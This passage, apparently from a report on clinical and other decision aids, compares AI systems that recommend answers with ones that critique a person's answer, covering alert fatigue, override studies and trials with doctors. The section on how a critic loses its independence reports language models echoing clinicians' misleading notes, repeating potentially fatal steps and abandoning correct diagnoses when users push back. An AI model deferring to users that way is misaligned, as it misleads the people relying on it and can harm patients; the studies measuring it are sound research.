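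These rates depend partly on how researchers measure them. Some record only which button the doctor clicked in the pop-up box. Others also search the patient's chart for later changes, because a doctor may dismiss the box and then lower the dose. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that had used both methods. Searching the charts raised measured acceptance from 18 to 47 per cent in one study, from 26 to 41 in another and from 40 to 66 in the third. Counting only clicks therefore makes doctors look more dismissive than they are, but searching charts also counts some changes that doctors would have made without the alert.

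### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate critic can produce mostly false alerts if mistakes are rare. Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 1 per cent are wrong. The critic catches 90 per cent of the wrong orders and flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. That makes 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so doctors have to read an average of 12 alerts to find one mistake.

In general, if *e* is the share of orders that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong orders that the critic catches and *f* the share of sound orders that it flags, then:

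share of alerts that are correct = *ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to a critic that catches 90 per cent of wrong orders.

| Orders that are wrong | Correct alerts if the critic flags 10% of sound orders | Correct alerts if it flags 1% of sound orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |

Catching more mistakes barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If the critic in the first example caught every wrong order, the share would rise only from 8 to 9 per cent. If the extra rules needed to do this flagged 15 per cent of sound orders instead of 10, the share would fall to 6 per cent. A hospital that adds a rule after every accident can easily cause such a fall.

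Errors were common in Penda's clinics, which may help explain why reviewers found so many of AI Consult's red alerts sound. Most hospital prescriptions are presumably fine, which makes it much harder for an order-entry critic to achieve a high share of sound alerts.

An override rate is also a poor measure of how well a doctor judges alerts. In the first example, a doctor who judged every alert correctly would override 92 per cent of them. One who dismissed 92 per cent at random would have the same rate but let through about 83 of the 90 mistakes that the critic had caught.

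Even a correct alert prevents harm only if the doctor acts on it and the patient would otherwise have been harmed. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off alerts. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, 49 of them potentially serious. They therefore prevented about one adverse effect for every 700 prescriptions with an alert, and one potentially serious effect for every 5,700.

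### Justified and harmful overrides

Researchers have pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts to separate sound overrides from mistakes. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these reviewers approved between 29 and 100 per cent of overrides. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0 to 95 per cent. Reviewers in the same study usually agreed closely, so careless reviewing is unlikely to explain the spread. The studies covered different alerts and used different criteria, so no single figure can describe how often an override is a mistake.

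In one study from that review, set in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, reviewers judged 82 per cent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Some of the alerts were plainly wrong. Doctors switching a patient from one blood thinner to another got a warning about giving both, because the software still counted the old drug as active. Others got an allergy warning for paracetamol when the patient's record showed a reaction to a pill that combined it with another drug.

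In Boston, possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers classed only four of the 56 injuries as definitely caused by the drug. But all five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked at drug injuries also found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

Interaction alerts may not make patients safer overall. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in all. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit.

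*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, is more favourable. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health reported a benefit. The review covered more kinds of alert, including warnings based on laboratory results, and its best evidence of benefit to patients came from a study of doses for people with poor kidney function. Drug-interaction alerts may be one of the weaker uses of a critic.

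### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means paying less attention to alerts after many have proved irrelevant. People might stop responding because they get too many alerts, see the same ones repeatedly, or have too much other work. They might also be right that most alerts are irrelevant, in which case ignoring them is good judgement rather than fatigue.

Researchers often use the term "alert fatigue" without deciding how to detect it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition, which was the number of alerts. They propose looking for a lasting fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline. This would avoid counting a doctor as fatigued for rejecting bad advice, but someone would have to judge which responses were appropriate.

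Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the explanations using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about allergies and drug interactions. For each measure, the table compares how often clinicians above and below the median accepted reminders.

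| Measure | Acceptance above the median | Acceptance below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted fewer of them, as did those who received more repeats for the same patient. The number of patients made almost no difference. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent fall in the likelihood of acceptance. Six newly introduced reminders were also followed to see whether responses declined as the novelty wore off. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a drop, and the patients who came later had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

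The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of them, which left little room for the rate to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted them about four times as often as doctors, but still rarely.

Ancker and colleagues found that after clinicians overrode a reminder, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88 per cent of the time. This fits both fatigue and good judgement, because a doctor's sound reason for rejecting a reminder in March may still hold in June. The researchers did not review whether the overrides were appropriate, so they could not tell fatigue from good judgement.

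*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating the two. It studied a single alert, a reminder that appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. Physicians could respond in several reasonable ways, including recording that the patient was already in treatment. The researchers examined 55,649 visits to 418 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, and counted how many reminders of any kind each physician had seen in the previous 90 days.

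Physicians who had seen fewer than 125 reminders responded to the depression alert in 39 per cent of visits, after adjustment for differences between physicians and patients. Those who had seen more than 720 responded in 20 per cent. Other reminders during the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded in 35 per cent of visits with no other reminders and in 30 per cent of visits with three or more. The depression alert was no less relevant for a physician who had seen hundreds of other reminders, so good judgement about it can't easily explain the drop from 39 to 20 per cent.

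Workload might explain some of it, though. Physicians who see more patients also see more reminders, and Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the number of patients. They also counted only clicks within the alert, so a physician who treated the depression without clicking counted as ignoring the alert.

Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study that looked directly at inappropriate overrides. Experts reviewed responses to interaction alerts about the blood thinner warfarin. The only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time.

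These studies give more support to alert volume and repetition as explanations for overrides than to workload or fading novelty. Good judgement explains many individual overrides, but it may also help cause the harmful ones. A doctor who has correctly dismissed 11 alerts in a row has learned that dismissing them works, and may dismiss the twelfth without reading it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism, in which overriding becomes a habit.

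People may also override a relevant alert because it appears at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician said they dismissed a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they opened the chart to do something else.

### Ranking, explaining and removing alerts

Many hospitals rank alerts by severity, so that only the worst interrupt the doctor forcefully. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results from a hospital with three levels:

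| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The mandatory level probably left prescribers little choice, so its high rate does not prove that they paid more attention. The bottom row is more useful to a designer because it shows that reminders made up 42 per cent of the alerts but only about 1 per cent of the interceptions. The hospital could have removed all the reminders and lost 517 of nearly 41,000 interceptions, but it would first need to know whether any of those 517 prevented serious harm.

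In the studies that Hussain and colleagues reviewed, neither ranking alerts nor requiring doctors to give a reason for an override clearly raised acceptance. Having to give a reason should make doctors think, but they can also click through the request without thinking. The most common reason they give is "will monitor", meaning they will watch the patient for side effects. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) found evidence of monitoring in only 36 per cent of the cases where doctors had promised it.

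Sending alerts to someone else was the only change that seemed to help. Doctors accepted 39 per cent of the advice that interrupted them in pop-up boxes, compared with 62 per cent of the advice that reached them in other ways, most often through a pharmacist who had received the alert. A pharmacist can discard irrelevant alerts before calling the doctor, and doctors may be more willing to take advice from a colleague. But only seven of the 22 systems compared used an alternative to pop-ups. The pharmacists' alerts also often concerned particular subjects, such as antibiotics, so the advice itself may have been better.

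Hospitals can also turn off alerts that people nearly always reject. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Retiring such alerts spares pharmacists interruptions, but the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that they pay more attention to the alerts that remain. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent, without changing their behaviour.

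Removing alerts carries some risk. The People's Pharmacy describes an overhaul that cut interaction alerts by 40 per cent, partly by taking patients' laboratory results into account. Two patient safety events followed during the study. It is unclear from the report whether they harmed anyone or how many such events occurred before the overhaul.

The Boston hospital made the opposite change when it switched to a commercial system from one its staff had tailored over many years. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found that both alerts and overrides became much more common. They found no drug injuries among 43 overrides of the most serious interaction warnings, but with so few cases they could easily have missed a true injury rate of up to about 7 per cent.

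### Blocking the order

If doctors click past warnings, a hospital can make the warnings harder to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to usual practice or to a "nearly hard stop", an alert that came close to blocking the order.

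The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of them set off an alert. The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57 per cent) with the near-block and 20 of 148 (14 per cent) in the control group, a change in prescribing that few other remedies have matched.

After six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients in the near-block group had not received a drug when they needed it. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of the four was harmed.

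Four patients had known delays, from only 194 alerts in the near-block group. If clinicians in that group had responded at the control group's rate, about 26 of those alerts would have had the desired response. The near-block therefore changed roughly 85 more orders, about 21 for each known delay. The trial was too small to show how much bleeding this prevented, so nobody can say whether the changed orders justified the delays.

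The measure of success also rested on the assumption that the alert was right. For these four patients, going ahead promptly would have been better, but the block prevented that. Overrides let harmful mistakes through, but they also protect patients when the critic is wrong. A near-absolute block therefore needs either a much lower false-alarm rate than a warning does or a quick way for someone with authority to lift it.

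### Filtering alerts with machine learning

A fixed rule gives the same warning about a pair of drugs for nearly every patient. Machine learning can consider more of a patient's history, including whether the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes MedAware, a commercial system that Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses to find likely prescribing errors. MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. Its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescribing.

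The last figure is probably a rate per alert. If so, the total number of changes fell to about a twelfth of its previous level, and the hospital would need to know whether the changes no longer being made were important. A system can easily produce few false alarms if it also misses most of the errors.

Results from two Boston medical centres address part of this worry. MedAware generated 10,668 alerts there, 68 per cent of which the existing system would not have produced, so MedAware was finding new problems as well as filtering old ones. Reviewers considered about 80 per cent of a sample clinically valid, ten times the share of correct alerts in the 1 per cent example. However, they reviewed only alerts that had appeared, so they could not tell how many errors MedAware had missed.

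Newer filters also use written notes. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines free-text descriptions of a patient's past reactions with data on each drug's ingredients. It gave fewer false allergy alerts and missed fewer real ones than ordinary rules, but its developers tested it on artificial patient records.

If designers train a filter to predict which alerts doctors will override, it will learn to hide those alerts, including the ones doctors override by mistake. Training it on experts' judgements or patients' outcomes would avoid this, but those data are much harder to collect.

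### What keeps users reading

Doctors keep heeding some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. The warnings appeared only 2,361 times from 2020 to 2024. Doctors accepted 63 per cent of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60 and 66 per cent.

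Doctors accepted 40 per cent of the warnings when the patient had a record of taking such a drug before, and 96 per cent when there was no such record. They seem to have read the warnings and weighed them against what they knew about the patient, although past use does not prove that the drug is safe.

To keep this kind of attention, a critic's alerts must be worth checking on average. The share of alerts that are correct, multiplied by the harm that a correct one prevents, has to outweigh the effort of checking one. If checking takes 30 seconds and 8 per cent of alerts are correct, finding each mistake takes about six minutes. That time is worthwhile if the mistake would have killed someone, but not if it was trivial. If 48 per cent are correct, finding each mistake takes about one minute, so many more kinds of mistake are worth looking for.

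Users also have to learn from experience that checking is worthwhile, and that experience includes every alert they see. The UCLA physicians responded less to a useful reminder after seeing hundreds of others, so several poor critics can lead users to ignore a well-designed one. Anyone adding a critic to a hospital, military targeting staff or other workplace therefore has to count the alerts people there already receive.

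## Comparing the two designs for accuracy

The closest thing to a direct test of the two designs is a trial in which everyone uses the same AI model, and the only difference is that some people see its answer before giving their own and others see it afterwards.

### Answering before or after the machine

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared consulting an AI system before and after answering, using 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Twenty-seven doctors gave the case to a customised version of GPT-4 at the start and wrote their answers with its help. The other 43 answered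 first, using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the same system and revised their answers. The markers did not know which group an answer came from.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 75 per cent is the second-opinion group's score before seeing the AI's answer. Doctors scored higher than this with the AI's help in either order. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16).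 This favours recommending, though it was a secondary outcome.

A likely reason is that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors were. Doctors who stay close to the answers of an AI that scores 87 per cent will do well, but those who have already committed to their own answer may be slower to change it. Second opinions still raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial is a weak test of how well doctors handle bad advice in each order.

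*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used much harder material, 82 case reports of rare hormonal diseases. Its system, PULSE, combines a language model with a medical literature search. PULSE's first choice was right in 57 per cent of cases. Working alone, junior specialists averaged 35 per cent and residents, who are still in training, 23 per cent. Five junior specialists then reviewed PULSE's output after making their own diagnoses, and six other doctors had that output from the start.

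| Doctors | When they saw PULSE's output | Correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 junior specialists | After their own diagnosis | 48–56% |
| 3 junior specialists | From the start | 45–60% |
| 3 residents | From the start | 49–62% |

The ranges overlap almost completely, and each group had so few doctors that differences in individual skill could hide or mimic an effect of the order.

Doctors who diagnosed first gave final answers that matched PULSE's more closely than those of doctors who had PULSE from the start (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75), although diagnosing first might be expected to make doctors more independent of the machine. Perhaps doctors who received a finished answer at the end could do little except keep their own diagnosis or switch, while the others mixed PULSE's suggestions with their own reading of the case.

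### Second opinions and critiques

Neither study quite tests critiquing, because a machine can give a second opinion without examining the person's reasoning and leave the person to find the differences.

Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested a second opinion of this kind. Nine eye doctors worked on 100 written cases, with three doctors per case. After recording their diagnoses and management plans, they read an answer that Google's medical model AMIE had produced from the case alone, and could revise their own. They changed their diagnoses in 32 per cent of cases and their plans in 38 per cent.

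AMIE's first choice was right 83.0 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for the doctors. After reading its answers, the doctors reached about 87 per cent. A machine can therefore help people who are already as accurate as it is, provided it makes different mistakes. The residents, who began at 90 per cent, did not improve significantly. The study had no group that looked at each case again without AMIE's answers, so part of the gain may have come from the second look.

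Unlike a separate answer, a critique can show that a doctor's plan overlooks a risk, because the reviewer has read the plan. *AI Consilium* lists things a useful second opinion can do besides change the diagnosis, such as identify missing or contradictory information and highlight risks that the first doctor underestimated. The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues did some of this. After giving its own diagnoses, it produced a table that compared them with the doctor's and criticised each one. The trial can't separate the effect of the table from that of the extra answer.

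Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared a recommending aid with one much closer to a pure critic. Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, used both aids, in random order, to choose funds for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. With the recommending aid, they pressed a button and received a list of funds to buy or sell. With the critic, they first wrote down what they meant to trade and why, and GPT-4o then inserted comments in their text pointing out gaps in the reasoning. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid recommending particular funds.

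The investors' task was to spread the money widely. After using the critic, they held funds covering 3.0 more countries on average, compared with 2.3 more after using the recommending aid, and they divided their money more evenly between countries. They spread money between industries slightly better with the recommending aid. These differences were small compared with the variation between participants, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the study does not establish that either aid was better.

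The results are clearer on how people used the two aids. With the recommending aid, 45 per cent of trades followed its suggestions. With the critic, 23 per cent of trades were not in the investor's original plan. More participants felt confident in their decisions with the recommending aid (86 per cent, compared with 67 per cent with the critic), and more reported new insights (67 per cent, compared with 52). A critic starts from the user's plan, so it may be less likely to lead someone to an option they had never considered.

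### How a critic loses its independence

A critic has to receive the person's answer, and if the critic is a language model, that answer can change its output. Everett and colleagues noticed this while reading their transcripts. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the earlier version of their paper, quotes their instruction to the system to analyse the case before considering anything the doctor had written. The team then compared the system's supposedly independent diagnoses with the doctors' in a sample of 58 cases.

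The system's list contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when it had received only the case, and 48 per cent of the time when it had also received the doctor's answers. The doctors had pasted in the case and their answers together, so the instruction could not keep the answers out of the system's input. A doctor who finds all three of their diagnoses on the list will probably take this as confirmation, even though the system may only have repeated them.

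Lopez, Everett and others then measured how much harm this does. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they ran eight language models in 21 configurations on 61 published hospital cases. Each model diagnosed each case first without a clinician's notes and then with them. Some notes gave expert reasoning and the correct diagnosis. Others imitated a clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed next steps that might delay care or injure the patient.

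The models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert notes. Some of this gain came from copying, since the notes contained the answer. When given the misleading notes, they listed it 5.4 points less often, and the fall was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o had the largest fall, 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78 per cent of the proposed steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, counting any step that appeared in at least one of 20 runs.

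This is a serious fault in a critic, because a critic is needed most when the person is wrong. AI Consult, the critic in the Kenyan clinics, used GPT-4o and worked from clinicians' own notes. The same weakness may explain some of the errors it missed, although Lopez and colleagues did not test AI Consult. Newer models may do better. In the GPT-5 and Qwen families, versions that reasoned at length before answering were less affected by misleading notes.

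Independence can also fail later, when the user argues back. Lopez and colleagues challenged models that had chosen the right diagnosis with a plausible argument for a wrong one. GPT-4o switched 97 per cent of the time. It also switched every time it was wrong and the argument was right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the user was right. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned at length gave up a correct diagnosis 6 to 7 per cent of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26 to 28 per cent of the time. A critic like that would usually repeat a false alarm even after the user had correctly answered it.

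The obvious remedy is to have the model analyse the case before it receives the person's answer. Software can enforce this in a way that an instruction cannot:

1. The program sends the model the case alone and stores the result.
2. The person commits to an answer.
3. In a separate request, the program sends the model both answers and asks for the differences and possible faults.
4. The person sees the stored answer, unaltered, beside the critique.

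Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own diagnosis first when using models that agree too readily, but they did not test whether this leads to better decisions. The stored diagnosis is independent of the person's plan, but the model still has to read the plan to critique it, so the plan can influence the critique. Fixed rules, such as the 20-mile storm warning, avoid this problem because the pilot's arguments don't affect them.

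The researchers tested two other remedies. The first was to add a statement to the clinician's notes that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning. In the three models they tried, this recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. It was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, which GPT-5 kept repeating about as often as before. The second was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32 to 5 per cent, while retaining 73 per cent of the helpful steps that experts had proposed.

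Giving the model the clinician's conclusion without the reasons made GPT-5 less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to. GPT-5 switched 17 per cent of the time when challenged without reasons and 46 per cent of the time with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 74 per cent of the time without reasons and 43 per cent with them. A designer would have to test the particular model in use.

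### When recommending beats critiquing

With so little direct evidence, it helps to work out what the comparison depends on. Suppose each decision is either right or wrong. With a recommending aid, the share of right decisions is

R = *r·h* + (1 − *r*)·*w*

where *r* is how often the aid is right, *h* is how often the user decides correctly when it is right, and *w* is how often the user decides correctly when it is wrong. With a critic, the share is

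C = *p* + (1 − *p*)·*d·a* − *p·f·b*

where

- *p* is how often the person is right without help
- *d* and *f*, as in the formula for alerts, are the shares of wrong and sound answers that the critic flags
- *a* is the share of detected errors that the person then corrects
- *b* is the share of false alarms that lead the person to spoil a sound answer.

The critic's formula starts from unaided accuracy, adds the mistakes that people correct after an alert, and subtracts the sound answers that they spoil. The two designs are equally accurate when R equals C, which happens when

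*r* = (C − *w*) / (*h* − *w*).

Take some illustrative numbers, chosen to show the method and not measured in any one study. People are right 80 per cent of the time alone. The critic detects 70 per cent of their errors, and they correct 60 per cent of those. It raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound answers, and people spoil 5 per cent of the answers it wrongly questions. Then

C = 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.7 × 0.6) − (0.80 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.80 + 0.084 − 0.004 = 0.88.

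Suppose people using a recommending aid decide correctly 97 per cent of the time when it is right and 50 per cent of the time when it is wrong, while people using the critic decide correctly 88 per cent of the time. To match the critic, the recommending aid has to be right at least (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.97 − 0.50), or about 81 per cent, of the time.

| How often the recommending aid is right | Right decisions with it | Right decisions with the critic | Right decisions with no aid |
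|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| 70% | 83% | 88% | 80% |
| 81% | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% | 80% |

In this example, a recommending aid that is right between 64 and 81 per cent of the time is better than no aid but worse than the critic. A trial that compared it only with no aid would make it look like a success and would not show that the critic was better.

The break-even point depends heavily on how people behave. If they correct only 20 per cent of the errors that the critic detects, perhaps because of alert fatigue, C falls to 0.82 and a recommending aid needs to be right only 69 per cent of the time. If they get better at rejecting bad recommendations, so that *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the break-even point falls to 67 per cent. Some of these quantities can be measured. The junior specialists who reviewed PULSE's output after diagnosing alone corrected 35 to 47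 per cent of their wrong diagnoses. This share corresponds to *d* multiplied by *a*, which is 42 per cent in the example.

So far the example has treated the critic and the recommending aid as separate machines, but a designer often has one model and must decide how to use it. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the model is right in a share *r* of cases, and its mistakes are unrelated to the person's. Used as a differential critic, the model flags the person's answer whenever its own differs, so it flags a share *r* of wrong answers and a share 1 − *r* of correct ones. With the other numbers unchanged, the designer should use the model to recommend if *r* is above about 84 per cent, and to critique otherwise.

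That result assumes people rarely abandon a correct answer when the machine disagrees. If they did so 30 per cent of the time instead of 5, recommending would be better at every level of accuracy where either design improved on no aid. Critiquing is therefore worthwhile only if people can tell good objections from bad ones reasonably well.

An experiment by Ma, Zhang and others, reported in *Beyond Recommender* (2024), gives some support to the idea of a break-even point. In the experiment, 140 people sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people do with about 80 per cent accuracy unaided. The AI was right either 90 or 65 per cent of the time, and the researchers told participants which. Everyone answered first and then received one of three kinds of help. A recommender gave the AI's answer with its reasons. An analyser showed the evidence for and against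 each category. A devil's advocate presented evidence against the person's answer and suggested another category to consider.

With the more accurate AI, people who used the recommender had significantly higher final accuracy than either of the other groups. With the less accurate AI, people who used the analyser had the highest accuracy, but the difference was significant only against the devil's advocate group. This fits the formulas, under which recommending is the better design when the machine is clearly more accurate than the person, but not when it is less accurate. Everyone had already answered before seeing the recommendation, so it served as a second opinion. It might have done more harm if people had seen it first.

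The devil's advocate was also an unusually poor critic. It objected to every answer, including those that matched the AI's own, so its detection and false-alarm rates were both 100 per cent. Its objections therefore gave people no information about whether an answer was wrong. Ma and colleagues found that the devil's advocate made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers, and participants were reluctant to go on using it. A critic that stayed silent when it had no objection might have done much better.

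### When some errors are worse than others

The formulas count every error equally, but in route planning, a dangerous route is much worse than one that wastes fuel. An aid can reduce total errors while leaving more of the dangerous ones. Suppose pilots plan 1,000 routes, again with invented numbers. The recommending aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and the critic checks only for danger.

| Aid | Dangerous routes | Wasteful routes | Total bad routes |
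|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Recommending aid | 39 | 38 | 77 |
| Critic for danger only | 15 | 104 | 119 |

The critic leads pilots to correct 85 of the 100 dangerous routes. It does nothing about wasteful routes, and its false alarms cause needless detours on four sound ones. The recommending aid leaves far fewer errors in total, but the critic is the better choice if a dangerous route is more than about 2.75 times as bad as a wasteful one. This result would change if the recommending aid's mistakes were mostly wasteful routes, so a designer needs to know both the number and the kind of errors each aid leaves.

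Accuracy alone can mislead, as an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows. The researchers gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some people had no AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty but received no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

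The researchers then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts and F is the share of false ones, the evidence threshold is

*c* = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who says yes more readily has a lower *c*. People who received recommendations set a significantly lower threshold than those without AI, and adding an explanation lowered it further. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation produced no significant change.

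A lower threshold is sometimes acceptable. The unaided participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and a lower threshold might help in testing for a treatable disease. But if saying yes means accusing someone of a crime, which is Benk and Miller's example, a system that makes people readier to say yes could do serious harm even if average accuracy stayed the same. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no different. All the participants were lay people, so it would take another experiment to show that professionals shift in the same way.

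### Designs in between

Many systems fall between recommending one answer and critiquing the user's. A system can offer several options, point out problems without ranking anything, delay its recommendation, or lay out the evidence and let the user decide.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested both designs with 32 professional pilots who had to choose an airport for an emergency landing or other diversion. One version of their program recommended up to three airports once the emergency began. Another made no recommendations but marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red throughout the flight, so the pilot already had some idea of the choices before anything went wrong. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

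Pilots using the version with only warnings thought more about matters the program did not cover, and they accepted it more readily than the recommendations. Reicherts and colleagues, who share two researchers with the pilot study, report that this version also led to less overreliance. Pilots decided faster with the combined version. It is a promising compromise because the pilot has already studied the surroundings when a recommendation appears. However, the researchers found that an interruption could break the pilot's train of thought.

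Zhang and colleagues also describe a tool for pathologists that marks parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without showing the estimated likelihood for each part. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, even though this produces more false leads. A pathologist who finds nothing in the marked areas can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. This design leaves the judgement to the pathologist but relies entirely on the tool for the areas that nobody examines.

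Removing recommendations altogether can also remove the benefit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a 2025 study, tested AI support for experts making decisions in medical emergencies. Participants made better decisions with a summary of patient information and recommendations than with no AI, but the summary alone did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. Recommendations that conflicted with a participant's first idea often made them reconsider it. The recommendations therefore served partly as critiques, because these experts had already formed an opinion.

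Some designers keep the recommendation but make people think before they can use it, an approach called cognitive forcing. The program may delay the recommendation, or it may require the person to enter an answer first, which turns the aid into a second-opinion design. Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that such measures increase engagement but that people dislike them. The measures also leave people without help during their first attempt, when they may need it most if the case is difficult.

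The wording of a forcing step also affects accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt on people checking plans and drafts written by AI. People judged whether the output contained errors more accurately when the prompt was about the plan's assumptions than when it was a "what if" prompt. The effect was small, but it suggests that directing people to something they can check is more useful than asking them to think harder.

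Evaluative AI goes further and drops the recommendation. Tim Miller, who co-authored the word-theme experiment (not Perry Miller, who developed ATTENDING), proposed that a system give evidence for and against each possible answer and leave the choice to the person. The analyser in the news experiment and the version of the word task without recommendations both worked this way, with mixed results.

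Evaluative AI also depends on the quality of its evidence. The analyser highlighted words that the same fallible model had treated as important, so if the model was wrong about a news item, the highlighted words could be misleading. Ma and colleagues suggest switching between designs, with the system recommending an answer when its confidence is high and analysing the options without recommending one when its confidence is low. This would use each design where it performed best in their experiment, but it depends on accurate confidence figures, and Zhang and colleagues point out that models can be wrong with high confidence.

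## What each design does to the user's skill

The trials that compared the two designs measured people's decisions while the aid was working, but people who use an aid for years may get better or worse at the task itself. This matters for both designs because users have to be able to spot a recommending aid's mistakes, or to produce a plan worth checking with a critiquing aid.

People tend to use "deskilling" for three different effects. A person can lose a skill they once had, which is deskilling in the strict sense. A learner can fail to acquire a skill because the machine does the work that would have taught it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling. Or a person can keep the skill but try less hard while using the aid. Each effect takes a different kind of study to detect.

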